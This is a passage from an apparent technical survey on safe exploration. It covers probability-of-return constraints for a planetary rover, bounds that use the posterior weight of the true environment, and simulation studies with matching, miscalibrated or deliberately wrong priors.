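The true probabilities cancel, and the remaining terms sum to at most 1. So 1/w_t never rises on average, which makes it a supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, the probability that a non-negative supermartingale ever reaches k times its starting value is at most 1/k. Setting k = 1/η gives the theorem. For the same reason, a gambler in a fair game has at most a one-in-twenty chance of multiplying a stake by twenty, since a higher chance would yield a profit on average.

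The observations do not have to be independent, and the agent may choose its actions based on earlier observations, as a rover does when choosing its route. For independent observations, Bengio and colleagues also prove that the posterior weight of the truth tends to 1, provided that no two candidates predict exactly the same data. The bound δ/w then shrinks towards δ. A rover can't rely on this, because two ledges that differ only in whether there is a ramp may look identical until something tries to climb. As long as they look identical, the ratio of their posterior weights equals the ratio of their prior weights.

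Bengio and colleagues also show that the theorem cannot be improved in general. Their example has two candidates, and a particular first observation is certain under the false one but has only probability η under the true one. With probability η, this observation therefore occurs and reduces the weight of the truth to roughly η times its prior value. The weight never recovers, because both candidates make the same predictions from then on. The streak comes close to this case. At a ledge without a ramp, it appears with probability 10% and cuts the weight of "no ramp" from 0.125 to 0.02, less than a sixth of its earlier value.

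### What a guarantee for the true environment costs

Putting the two bounds together, with probability at least 1 − η over the data,

$$f(M^*)\;\le\;\frac{\delta}{\eta\,w_0}\quad\text{at all times.}$$

Suppose M* has prior weight 0.01 and the operators accept η = 0.05. The posterior weight of M* then stays above 0.0005 with probability at least 95%. To keep the true probability of failure at or below 10%, the operators need δ = 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.00005. The planner therefore has to require a 99.995% chance of return under its belief to guarantee at least a 90% chance in the real environment, and this guarantee holds with only 95% confidence.

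An environment can easily have a prior weight as small as 0.01. Suppose the rover's path crosses ten unknown squares, and it believes each has an independent 1% chance of being a trap. The environment with a trap only in one particular square then has prior weight 0.01 × 0.99⁹, or about 0.009. With traps only in two particular squares, the weight is about 0.00009, and the same promise requires a δ of about 0.0000005. The environment with no traps has weight 0.90. So the bound is very weak if there are traps, and strong only if there are none, when the rover hardly needs it.

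Such a small δ also rules out most useful plans. The rover knows that each climb up the sandy ramp fails 2% of the time, so no descent there could satisfy δ = 0.00005, even though the operators would accept a 10% chance of failure. The requirement has to be this strict because the average chance of failure under the rover's belief can be the same whether the ramp is sandy or the rover assigns a small probability to environments where return is impossible.

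An operator who cares about a single decision can get a cheaper guarantee. Let F(M) be the probability of failure in M averaged over the data as well, before the rover has seen any. The constraint holds for all possible data, so the average of F over the prior is also at most δ. The truth's own term in that average is w₀F(M*), which gives

$$F(M^*)\;\le\;\delta/w_0.$$

With w₀ = 0.01, a limit of δ = 0.001 is now enough to keep the overall chance of failure at or below 10%. At a ledge without a ramp, w₀ is 0.125 and δ is 0.02, so the bound is 16%, while the true figure is 10%. The stricter limit of 0.00005 is needed for a guarantee that holds at every moment at once. It suits a rover that replans after every step and has to report its risk each time. Even then, the bound applies to each plan separately, and the risks of a series of descents still add up.

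Both bounds hold even if the prior is badly calibrated, because they depend on the prior only through the weight it gives the true environment. The bounds weaken as that weight shrinks, and if it is zero there is no bound, as in the case of the trap that the belief leaves out.

### When the truth has weight zero

A prior can cover M* and still give it no weight. Suppose the unknown quantity is the chance that a climb on the sandy ramp succeeds, and the prior spreads smoothly over all values from 0 to 1. Each exact value, including the true one, then has zero weight, even though every interval of values has some. So w = 0, and δ/w is undefined. More data will not help, because the true value's weight stays at zero even as the posterior concentrates around it. Priors over transition probabilities are normally of this kind, including the simplest ones that Behzadian and colleagues mention, which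 are independent Dirichlet distributions for each state and action.

The obvious repair is to use the weight of a neighbourhood. Let A be a set of environments that includes M*, and suppose that the probability of failure in M* exceeds that in any other member of A by at most ε. Then every member of A fails with probability at least f(M*) − ε, and so

$$f(M^*)\;\le\;\frac{\delta}{\beta(A)}+\varepsilon.$$

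With δ = 0.01, half the belief in A and ε = 0.01, the true failure probability is at most 3%.

This only works if similar environments have similar chances of return, and without a deadline they may not. Suppose each attempt to climb a ramp succeeds with probability 0.001 and otherwise leaves the rover unharmed at the bottom. With unlimited time, the rover will get home with probability 1. On a second ramp, where the success probability is 0, it never will. A difference of 0.001 in the chance of a successful climb therefore changes the return probability from 0 to 1. With a deadline of 100 attempts, the rover gets home on the first ramp only 9.5% of the time, so the return probabilities differ by 9.5 percentage points.

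In general, a deadline limits how much small differences between environments can change the probability of return. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. If two environments' next-state distributions are within κ of each other in this distance for every state and action, then a policy's probabilities of returning within H steps in the two environments differ by at most Hκ. Moldovan and Abbeel's variant with a time limit is therefore the version to use with a continuous family of environments.

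We also need a lower limit on the posterior weight of the neighbourhood A. Ville's inequality does not give one directly, because the data come from M* and not from the average of the environments in A. But if every member of A is within κ of M* at each step, then n observations can shift the relevant probabilities by at most nκ. The weight of A therefore stays above η times its prior weight throughout those n observations with probability at least 1 − η − nκ. With n = 100 and κ = 0.0001, the nκ term lowers this probability bound by one percentage point.

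Such a neighbourhood is tiny. Under a uniform prior on one unknown probability, the values within 0.0001 of the truth have a weight of about 0.0002. With η = 0.05 and a target of 10%, δ has to be about 0.000001. With three independent unknown probabilities, the prior weight falls to about 8 × 10⁻¹², and no realistic plan would meet the δ this requires.

Long-run results are more encouraging, but they need conditions that a rover may not meet. Bengio and colleagues cite the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. Under this theorem, if a smooth model has finitely many parameters and the observations are independent, the posterior narrows around the true parameter, and its width shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of observations. With infinitely many parameters, the posterior may concentrate around the wrong values. In *Uncertainty quantification using martingales for misspecified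 Gaussian processes*, for example, Neiswanger and Ramdas (2020) drew one function from a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over whole functions, and tried to estimate it using a Gaussian process with the wrong settings as the prior. The posterior was already confident and wrong after three observations, and it had still not recovered after sixty.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, prove a long-run result without assuming that the agent can always get back. Their agent considers a countable set of environments that includes the true one. They take just enough of the most probable environments to cover a fixed share of the posterior, and show that in the limit all of these make the same predictions as the true environment about what will happen under the policy the agent is following. The proof extends to another policy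 only if the agent keeps choosing that policy's actions with at least a fixed fraction of the probability that policy gives them. A return policy that the rover never practises does not meet this condition. After years of driving around the plateau, the rover's most probable environments might still make different predictions about the climb, even if their predictions about the plateau all match.

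A bound can also avoid weights altogether. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) bounds an agent's true regret by the total variation distance between the true distribution of what will happen and the distribution that the posterior predicts. The same idea works for return, because the belief-relative failure probability is the probability of failure under the predicted distribution. The true failure probability therefore exceeds it by at most the distance between the two distributions. This holds for continuous families too, but nobody can compute the distance without knowing M*. At a ledge without a ramp, the distance is 0.98, and adding δ = 0.02 gives a bound of 1 on the true failure probability.

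Unlike the bound δ/w, the lower limit on the posterior also holds for a continuous family, with densities in place of weights. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, show that the prior density divided by the posterior density, both taken at the true value, is a martingale, meaning that it stays the same on average. Ville's inequality then implies that, with probability at least 1 − η, the posterior density at the true value always stays above η times the prior density there. At each time, the values whose posterior density is above η times their prior density form a confidence set, and with probability at least 1 − η all of these sets contain the true value. Any prior that is positive everywhere will do, and Waudby-Smith and Ramdas call it a "working" prior because nobody has to believe it. *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood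 Mixing* (2025) gives a similar construction for any prior that does not depend on the data.

Suppose that 100 expendable test vehicles have tried the sandy ramp and all of them climbed it. Under a uniform prior, the belief-relative probability that the next climb fails is 1/102, or about 1%. The posterior density at a success probability θ is 101θ¹⁰⁰, which exceeds 0.05 when θ is above 0.927. So, with 95% confidence, a climb fails at most 7.3% of the time. This bound is higher than 1% partly because it must hold after every climb, not only after the hundredth. A standard bound for exactly 100 climbs would give 3%.

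A density cannot replace w in δ/w, because w must be a share of the belief. A planner that uses the confidence set has to check the return in every environment in the set, which is a different kind of constraint from Moldovan and Abbeel's.

Neiswanger and Ramdas apply the same martingale to Gaussian processes. Their confidence bands contain the true function at all times with the stated probability, even when the prior is wrong, but they are wider than the usual bands and very wide at first. The method still assumes that the noise model is correct. They write that inference is "essentially impossible" if the prior and the noise model are both arbitrarily wrong.

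### When the prior is miscalibrated

The average over many environments also depends on the prior, but in a way that allows a more exact account of the damage. Let p be the prior and q the distribution from which environments really come. Since f always lies between 0 and 1, replacing p by q can raise its average by at most the total variation distance between them:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[f]\;\le\;\delta+\mathrm{TV}(p,q).$$

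Alternatively, if no environment is more than ρ times as common in reality as in the prior, then each term of the sum grows by a factor of at most ρ, and

$$\mathbb{E}_q[f]\;\le\;\rho\,\delta.$$

Both bounds also hold for a rover that learns. A wrong prior about how common ramps are does not change what a given ledge looks like, so the joint distributions of data and environment under p and q are no further apart than the distributions of the environment alone. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, prove as an intermediate step that the two distances are equal in total variation.

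Which bound is better depends on the error. If δ is 0.01, a distance of 0.1 allows failures to rise to 11%, while a ratio of 2 allows only 2%. At the ledges, the rover expects 70 of 80 to have ramps, but only 40 do. The distance is therefore 0.375, and the largest ratio is 4, because the rover expects an eighth of the ledges to have no ramp and half have none. The rover expects to be lost at 1.25% of all ledges but is lost at 5%, four times as many.

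Among the ledges where the rover descends, though, losses are about six times as common as its belief predicts. This is consistent with the bound, which applies to the average over all ledges, including those where the rover does not descend. Streaks are also rarer than predicted, so the extra losses fall on fewer descents. An operator who counts only the missions that went ahead will see a higher loss rate than ρδ suggests.

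Small errors in a prior can add up when a plan depends on many unknowns. Return to the ten independent squares, each of which the rover believes to be a trap with probability 1%, and suppose that the real figure is 5%. A route across all ten fails if any of them is a trap:

$$\text{in belief: } 1-0.99^{10}=9.6\%,\qquad\text{in fact: } 1-0.95^{10}=40\%.$$

Under the rover's belief, the route meets the 90% requirement, but the rover makes it across only 60% of the time. The prior is wrong by just four percentage points for each square, but over ten squares the total variation distance grows to 0.306. Adding this to the 9.6% chance of failure under the prior gives the true failure probability of about 40%, so the first bound is exact here. The ratio bound is useless because the environment in which all ten squares are traps is 5¹⁰ (nearly ten million) times as likely as the rover believes, even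 though it is so rare that it hardly matters.

A miscalibrated prior also affects what the rover does, and this is what Simchowitz and colleagues study. They compare two copies of a Bayesian learner in the same surroundings, one with the right prior and one with a wrong prior, and ask how much reward the second one loses. The learner uses Thompson sampling, which means that at each step it draws one candidate environment from its posterior and takes the action that would be best there. Over H steps, if the rewards of the actions differ by at most B, the loss is at most

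$$2H^2\cdot\mathrm{TV}(p,q)\cdot B.$$

One factor of H appears because the wrong prior can lead to a different action at any step, and the other because that action can affect up to H steps of reward. With a distance of 0.01 and B = 1, the loss over ten steps is at most 2 out of a possible 10. Over fifty steps the bound equals the largest possible loss, 50, so it guarantees nothing. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that some priors cause losses of this order.

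The theorem requires a learner's choices to change only gradually as its posterior changes. A planner with a safety threshold violates this requirement because it may descend at a posterior of 0.981 but stay at home at 0.979. A slightly wrong prior could therefore make the rover forgo a whole mission's worth of exploration or begin a mission it should have refused.

Simchowitz and colleagues also argue that many tasks are too short for data to correct a wrong prior, so they object to the common view that such a prior does little harm as long as it gives the truth some weight. Traps strengthen this objection, because the agent may observe nothing more after its first serious mistake. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* (2024) analyses learners whose data follow one distribution while they update their beliefs under another, and its error bound includes a misspecification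 term that it describes as irreducible.

A prior can be learned from experience in many separate environments. In one setting that Simchowitz and colleagues analyse, the number of environments needed grows with the inverse square of the permitted total variation distance, so halving that distance takes four times as many environments. In a simulation with six actions and ten steps per environment, their learner needed thousands of environments, and after 5,000 it performed about as well as a learner that started with the correct prior. Those environments had no traps, and each attempt began afresh.

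## Simulations with matching and altered priors

In a simulation, unlike a real mission, the experimenter can test a return guarantee by choosing the true environment and repeating the trip thousands of times. If the planner computes a 98% chance of return, the simulated rover should get home in about 98% of the runs. The experimenter can also deliberately give the rover a wrong prior and count how many more runs end without a return. The first experiments with the return constraint included neither test, but they did show that the constraint changes where an agent goes.

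### Grid worlds with random heights

Moldovan and Abbeel first tried their method on rectangular grids in which every square has a height from 1 to 5. The agent can move to a neighbouring square that is at most one level higher than its own. If it tries to climb further, it stays where it is. This means it can drop off any cliff but can't climb back up one that is two or more levels high. On entering a square, it sees the exact heights of all the squares around it. Under the prior, the heights are independent and each of the five values has a probability of 1/5.

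The agent earns a bonus for each move proportional to the number of unseen squares the move would uncover. In one of the small worlds Moldovan and Abbeel illustrate, an agent that follows this bonus without the constraint gets stuck on its third move. In the same world, the constrained agent at first refuses a move because it sees no way back, but makes that move later, after seeing more of the map.

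A larger comparison used randomly generated square grids, with some squares turned into walls to vary how easily an agent gets stuck. There were 1,000 experiments on 10×10 grids, 500 on 20×20, 100 on 30×30 and 20 on 40×40. The constrained agent uncovered a larger fraction of the grid than unconstrained agents that used the same bonus or either of two older ones. A constraint can increase exploration because an agent without one may get stuck at the bottom of a pit and uncover nothing more.

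Moldovan and Abbeel do not say how they drew the true heights. If they drew them uniformly from 1 to 5, the prior over heights matches the simulated worlds exactly. They also don't say whether the belief includes the walls, which could matter a good deal. Suppose the only way back leads through one unseen square, and four of the five possible heights would let the agent through. A belief without walls gives an 80% chance of return. If a fifth of all squares are really walls, the true chance is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. The experiment may therefore have unintentionally tested a wrong prior.

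In their 2011 workshop version, Moldovan and Abbeel used the same uniform prior but required a return probability of 1, and showed sample trajectories in two worlds. Under this requirement, the agent can make a move only if it could return whatever the heights of the unseen squares, so the exact probabilities in the prior don't matter. The same moves are allowed whether the prior gives height 5 a probability of 1% or 20%. An allowed move could be unsafe only if the real environment contains something the prior leaves out, such as a wall.

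### A simulated rover on Mars

The 2012 paper's other experiment uses a map of a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The map comes from HiRISE, a camera orbiting the planet, and is accurate to about a quarter of a metre. Moldovan and Abbeel divided the area into 5,000 squares with sides of 20 metres and let a rover explore it for 15,000 steps, with the slope limits described earlier.

The rover's prior treats the heights of the squares as independent Gaussian variables. The expected height of each square comes from a smoothed version of the HiRISE map. The variance of the height is the roughness of the map nearby plus an allowance for measurement error with a standard deviation of 25 cm. As it drives, the rover measures the heights around it much more precisely, with a standard deviation of about 2 cm at 20 metres.

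Moldovan and Abbeel scored each run by how much it reduced the entropy of the height map, a measure of the rover's remaining uncertainty about the terrain:

| Required probability of return | Entropy reduction | Mean planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| No constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater, so even the strictest of the three constraints more than doubled what the rover learned. A rover with a required probability of 1 could not explore at all, presumably because a Gaussian belief never completely rules out any height. A rover with a 0.98 constraint on the average MDP, which treats a fixed unknown as a fresh random draw on every attempt, did as badly as the unconstrained rover.

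The paper does not specify whether the simulated rover drove over heights taken from the HiRISE map or drawn at random from the prior. If they were drawn from the prior, the prior was correct by construction. If they came from the map, the rover's expected heights were a smoothed version of the true heights. In either case, the rover's belief and the terrain both came from the same orbital data, so the experiment could not reveal an error in those data.

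An error of this kind could matter. On a slope that the map shows as an even 4 degrees, each square is 1.40 metres higher than the one before, and the rover's limit of 5 degrees allows a rise of 1.75 metres. If the map's errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 25 cm per square, there is a 16% chance that the real step is too steep to climb. If the standard deviation is 50 cm, the chance is 31%. A rover that assumed 25 cm when the true value was 50 cm would underestimate the danger by about half until it got close enough to measure the slope.

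### Counting returns

Moldovan and Abbeel's results measure how much the agents explored and how long the planning took, not how often the agents returned successfully, so they are at best indirect evidence of safety. An agent that gets stuck early will explore little, so a high score suggests that the agent kept moving for a long time. But a rover could map most of the area and then drive into a trap just before the end. The rover with the highest score in the table had a required return probability of only 0.70, and its score doesn't show whether it could still get home after step 15,000.

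The grid worlds would have been suitable for a direct test. At a true failure rate of 2%, an agent fails to return in about 20 of 1,000 worlds, give or take four or five, so a true rate of 4% would have been easy to detect. The 20 runs on the largest grids would have been too few, because an agent with a 2% failure rate returns in all 20 about two-thirds of the time. The experimenters would also have had to decide which state counts as home, because the published algorithm moves the home state along with the agent.

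This omission is also common in related fields. *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026), which studies planners that limit a robot's probability of collision, finds no systematic comparison in the literature between the collision probabilities these planners predict and the actual collision rates. The scattered results it cites often show far fewer collisions than the limit allows. A robot that overestimates danger this way may freeze.

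*Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (2025) compares promised and achieved success rates. Its planner was tested on missions in 61 simulated environments at promised success rates of 95%, 90% and 85%. It achieved 98.4%, 96.7% and 95.1%, failing one, two and three missions respectively. A competing planner with the same targets achieved only 93%, 77% and 75%. The environments came from the distribution that the guarantee assumes, but the test was fairly small. Even a planner with a true failure rate of 7.5% would have about a 5% chance of failing at most once in 61 missions.

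### Three priors on a slippery bridge

Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023), in *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*, ran one algorithm with three different priors in the same simulated world and counted the failures. The agent fails when it enters an unsafe square, not when it loses a return path. It can see which squares within two steps are unsafe and is unsure only of where its own actions will take it. Each failure ends an episode, and the agent starts the next one with everything it has learned.

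The belief for each state and action is a Dirichlet distribution over the possible next states. It starts with a weight for each next state, and the agent adds 1 to the corresponding weight every time it observes a transition. The mean probability of a next state is its share of the total weight. The agent uses these means to estimate the risk of each action, which is the probability of entering an unsafe square within the next two steps if it takes that action now and then does whatever it believes is safest.

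A mean risk of 1% could rest on a hundred observations or on hardly any, so Mitta and colleagues add a margin for ignorance. They approximate the variance of the risk by treating the risk as a linear function of the transition probabilities near their means. Then they apply Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often any random quantity can exceed its mean by a given amount. If ϱ̄ is the mean risk and V̄ the approximate variance, the agent can be confident to degree C that the risk is at most

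$$\Phi=\bar\varrho+\sqrt{\bar V\,\frac{C}{1-C}}.$$

For example, suppose a belief has a total weight of 100, with 1 on an unsafe square. The mean risk of the next step is 1%, with a standard deviation of about 1%, so Φ is about 4% at 90% confidence. The agent may take an action if its Φ is below a fixed limit. If no action qualifies, the agent takes the one with the lowest mean risk.

The required confidence C falls towards 0 as the agent keeps visiting the same square, so that the agent doesn't stay too cautious. But C depends on how often the agent has visited the square, not on how often it has tried each action there, so the margin shrinks even for actions it has never tried and knows nothing more about. Mitta and colleagues prove that the estimated risk converges to the true risk if the agent visits every reachable state and action infinitely often, but a cautious agent tries to avoid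 some of them.

The world is a grid of 20 by 20 squares in which the agent has to cross a narrow bridge between unsafe squares. It has five actions: it can move in four directions or stay put. Each action has the intended effect 96% of the time, and each of the four other effects occurs 1% of the time. The priors differ in how much weight they put on the intended effect:

- The flat prior gives weight 1 to every outcome, so each has a mean probability of 20%.
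- The weak prior gives weight 12 to the intended outcome and 1 to each of the others, which means 75% and 6.25%.
- The accurate prior gives weight 96 to the intended outcome and 1 to each of the others, so its means equal the true probabilities.

Mitta and colleagues trained ten agents in each setting. The averages per agent were:

| Prior | Risk limit | Episodes | Successful crossings | Unsafe entries |
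|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.33 | 500 | 404.3 | 54.2 |
| Flat | 0.01 | 1,500 | 506.0 | 417.9 |
| Weak | 0.33 | 500 | 424.3 | 32.1 |
| Weak | 0.01 | 500 | 384.6 | 0.5 |
| Accurate | 0.01 | 500 | 407.4 | 14.4 |
| Accurate | 0.0033 | 500 | 421.3 | 1.1 |
| No risk limit (ordinary Q-learning with a penalty) | – | 1,500 | 414.6 | 990.5 |

At the same limit of 0.01, the accurate prior led to almost thirty times as many unsafe entries as the weak one. Mitta and colleagues attribute this to where the agents walked. An agent with the accurate prior correctly puts the chance of slipping into a neighbouring unsafe square at 1%, accepts that risk, and regularly walks beside such squares. An agent with the weak prior overestimates the chance at 6.25%, and this error acts as a safety margin by keeping the agent one square further away.

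The flat prior exaggerates the danger of slipping even more, but a pessimistic prior protects an agent only if it has somewhere safe to wait. At the strict limit, the flat prior produced one of the worst results in the table. Every action near an unsafe square looked too risky, so the agent had to fall back on the action with the lowest mean risk. At first all the actions looked equally risky, and it chose one at random. If nothing bad happened, that action then looked safer than the rest, and the agent repeated it on every later visit. One agent chose to stay on a square near the start and kept doing so, episode after episode, until it slipped off.

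No prior understated the chance of slipping, so the experiment does not test the error that would most worry a rover's operators. The flat and weak priors did understate the danger of walking straight into an unsafe square. For the first step, the estimated risk was 20% under the flat prior and 75% under the weak prior, while the true figure is 96%. The weak prior's error made no difference because 75% exceeds both limits. Under the flat prior, the 20% risk could satisfy the limit of 0.33 once the required confidence had fallen below about 0.39 (or somewhat lower, counting the second step). Some of the 54.2 unsafe entries may have happened this way, but Mitta and colleagues do not break them down by cause.

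We also can't tell from the table whether the computed risks were correct. With the accurate prior and a limit of 1%, agents entered an unsafe square in 2.9% of episodes. This doesn't contradict the limit, which covers only one action and the two steps after it, while crossing the bridge takes at least 22 steps.

A second version added diagonal moves, which raised the number of actions to nine. In 500 episodes, the agent with the weak prior and the strict limit crossed only 17.6 times and made 14.5 unsafe entries, while the agent with the accurate prior crossed 391.7 times and made 15.4 unsafe entries. The first agent's extra caution prevented nearly all of the crossings but hardly reduced the unsafe entries.

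Mitta and colleagues also tested the flat prior in a version of Pac-Man, stopping each run as soon as the agent had won more than 75% of its games. An agent that looked three steps ahead reached that point after 275 games, 68 of them losses, while one that looked two steps ahead took 311 games and lost 77. Because of the stopping rule, both agents lost about 25% of their games, so the comparison can show only that looking further ahead got the agent to that point sooner. With only one agent in each setting, that difference may be luck.

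### Experiments that make the model wrong on purpose

A few experiments from 2025 and 2026 alter the model in the dangerous direction. The clearest comes from outside research on safe exploration. *SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) simulates a software agent that has to decide whether an action such as deleting a file is safe when its stored information may be out of date. Each episode has three to six candidate "worlds", one of which is true. The agent keeps a set of plausible worlds, built to contain the true one at least 95% of the time, and acts only if the action is safe in all of them. If it can't decide, it can run a harmless check or refuse to act.

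Akewar and Ranjan then removed the true world from the list of candidates in a growing share of the episodes. They tested 4,000 episodes in each of ten repetitions:

| Episodes without the true world | Unsafe actions | Tasks completed | Refusals to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.6% | 97.4% | 0% |
| 2.0% | 3.9% | 96.1% | 0% |
| 5.0% | 6.2% | 93.8% | 0% |
| 10.1% | 10.1% | 89.9% | 0% |

By the last row, the rate of unsafe actions is twice the 5% that the method guarantees when the list is complete. This implies that the agent acted unsafely in about three-quarters of the episodes where the true world was missing from its list. More troubling, it never refused to act, though it could have done so in every episode. Its checks could only distinguish between the worlds on its list, so once they had eliminated all but one, the agent had no remaining doubt. This is a toy simulator with exact safety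 labels, as Akewar and Ranjan acknowledge, so the percentages won't carry over to other systems. The mechanism would be the same for a rover whose belief doesn't include the possibility of a crust over dust.

How much a wrong model matters also depends on which part of it is wrong. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) describes a simulated agent whose model contains a variable that determines which goal is active. With heavy random noise on that variable, 35 of 240 episodes ended in a hazard, 8 ran out of time and 197 succeeded. In the hazard cases the paper illustrates, the agent had committed to the wrong goal. The model's total prediction error did not indicate which episodes would go wrong. A single number for the distance between a belief and the truth, like the total variation distance in the bounds above, has a similar weakness because it limits the worst case but does not show whether the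 error affects the agent's decisions.

*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) compares its method with one that assumes every action has its intended effect, although the simulated robot sometimes ends up elsewhere. In the two trajectories the paper illustrates, the comparison method entered states with danger values of 4.05 and 6.94, above the limit of 4. The paper's own method accounts for random movement and exceeded the limit less often. Its violations came mostly from poorly chosen settings in its Gaussian-process model of the terrain.

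When mistakes are recoverable, even a badly wrong prior may do little harm. *Belief-Aware Multi-Agent Path Finding under Map Uncertainty* (2026) studies teams of robots that do not know which places on their map are blocked. In one test, the prior gave each place a probability in line with its true chance of being open. In another, the order was reversed, so the places most likely to be open had the lowest probabilities. The success rate fell only from 90.9% with the correct prior to 88.5% with the reversed one, and the correct prior lowered the cost of successful routes by 3.4%. Robots that assumed every unknown place was open, and replanned when one turned out to be blocked, succeeded slightly more often than with either prior, at 91.2%. A robot next to a blocked place can see that it is blocked, so a wrong guess usually leads to a detour, whereas the rover at the ledge finds out that its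 guess was wrong only after it has driven down.

Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, ran a larger study, with five environments, 21 configurations and 100 repetitions of each. Their agent estimates the transition probabilities as it goes, and a shield blocks actions that look too dangerous under the estimate. They kept the priors fixed and left varying them to future work. They also gave the agent the full list of possible transitions, so it never encountered a transition that its model had ruled out. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) warns that a shielded agent may violate its safety requirement if that list is wrong.

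Brorholt and colleagues did vary how many steps ahead the shield looks. In one environment, the agent chooses between two roads and then follows its choice for 100 steps. One road is safe, while the other gives a higher reward but is dangerous. The final policy ended in an unsafe state 40.1% of the time when the shield looked 75 steps ahead or fewer, the same as with no shield, and never when it looked 100 steps ahead or more. Assuming too short a recall time could endanger a rover in the same way, because the planner would give too little weight to later dangers.

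Their results also include another case of caution that backfires. In a simulation of collision avoidance between aircraft, the shielded agent's final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, compared with 7.3% for the unshielded agent's. Brorholt and colleagues suggest that the shielded agent found a mediocre route early on. Since the shield had little data about other routes, it rated them as more dangerous and kept the agent on the one it had found. Mitta's agents with the flat prior got stuck on their first harmless action for much the same reason.

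Some tests change too much at once to isolate the effect of a wrong model. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) varies physical properties such as mass, friction and damping, and tests agents on values not used in training. These tests also add obstacles, so either change could explain a rise in collisions.

### How far a simulated failure rate carries

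A failure rate from a simulation is an average over the environments the experimenter included. *In-Context Pure Exploration in Continuous Decision Spaces* considers how such an average changes when a trained agent, which no longer learns between tasks, moves to environments from a different prior. The agent's success rate in each environment stays the same, and only the weights change. So if an experimenter reports failure rates separately for each type of environment, anyone with a different estimate of how common those types are can recalculate the average without rerunning the simulation. For example, the 10% loss rate at ledges without a ramp stays the same however common ramps are. Moldovan and Abbeel's results can't be recalculated this way because they include no failure rates.

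Simulation can also run enough trips to check guarantees that no space agency could check with real rovers. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 2% takes 149 trips without a failure. In the earlier example, the operators needed a limit of 0.00005 for a guarantee in the true environment, and checking that limit would take about 60,000 trips without a failure. A computer can run that many overnight if planning is fast, but would take far longer at the Mars experiment's six seconds per step.

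More runs make the estimate more precise only for the environments in the simulator. When experimenters reverse a prior or delete the true world, they choose the size of the error, so the result is a failure rate for an error of that size. Finding out how far an actual rover's prior is from the actual surface of Mars requires measurements on Mars. Programmers can add soft ground to a simulator once they think of it, but until they do, no number of runs will include a rover sinking into soft ground.

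## Overconfident posteriors: causes and measurements

Even if a rover starts from a reasonable prior and applies Bayes' rule correctly, its posterior can still be far too narrow. The update depends on the rover's assumptions about how each environment produces data. If those assumptions are wrong, more driving can make the rover more certain without making it more accurate.

### Fifty crossings on five kinds of ground

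Suppose a rover has crossed 50 patches of ground and returned safely each time. It starts with a uniform prior on the failure rate q and treats the crossings as independent, so the likelihood of its record is (1 − q)⁵⁰. Under the posterior, the next crossing fails with probability 1/52, or about 1.9%. The planner accepts the crossing because this is below its limit of δ = 0.02.

But the 50 crossings covered only five kinds of ground, with ten patches of each, and the patches of any one kind either all support a rover or all fail. After the first safe crossing of a kind, the other nine add no information. The rover therefore has only five informative observations, and the likelihood is (1 − q)⁵, where q is now the share of kinds that fail. The probability that a new kind of ground fails is 1/7, or about 14%, and the 95% upper limit on q rises from 5.7% to 39%.

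Patches that are similar but not identical can also make the posterior overconfident. If outcomes on two patches of the same kind have a correlation of 0.2, the usual correction for clustered samples reduces 50 crossings to the equivalent of about 18 independent ones. The predicted failure rate is then roughly 5%.

The rover's overall record may not reveal the mistake. If nine in ten of its later crossings are on the five familiar kinds of ground, its average risk is a tenth of 14%, or 1.4%, which is below the 1.9% it predicted. All of that risk comes from new kinds of ground, and an exploration bonus sends the rover there.

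### When every hypothesis is wrong

The independence assumption makes the rover's model misspecified, because none of its hypotheses describes ten crossings that must all turn out alike. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, reviews what the posterior does in such cases. Under standard conditions, it settles on the hypothesis closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over data from the true distribution g, of the logarithm of the true probability divided by the probability under the hypothesis. After n independent observations, two hypotheses with equal prior weight have posterior odds of about

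$$\log\frac{\beta(\theta_1)}{\beta(\theta_2)}\;\approx\; n\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,\theta_2)-\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,\theta_1)\big].$$

Only the difference between the two divergences affects the odds, so the posterior can strongly favour one hypothesis even when both are badly wrong. If the divergence for θ₁ is smaller by 0.05 nats, the odds in its favour after 200 observations are about 22,000 to one.

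*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) illustrates this with a coin, and the same reasoning applies to a rover climbing a ramp. Suppose the rover believes that each climb succeeds either 80% or 20% of the time. Every success multiplies the odds in favour of 80% by four, and every failure divides them by four. If the true rate is 60%, then 60 successes in 100 climbs give odds of 4²⁰, about a trillion to one, in favour of 80%. The rover predicts that 20% of climbs will fail, when 40% do, and further climbs make it more certain. If the true rate is 50%, the two hypotheses are equally wrong, but chance still produces odds of at least a million to one for one of them in 37% of series of 100 climbs.

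Allowing every rate between 20% and 80% fixes this example, as Grünwald and van Ommen point out, but models with many unknowns can have the same problem even when they leave no such gap. *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties* (2026) illustrates the general case simply by fitting a straight line to data from a sine curve. As the number of observations grows from 15 to 50 to 250, the posterior's predictions tighten around the straight line.

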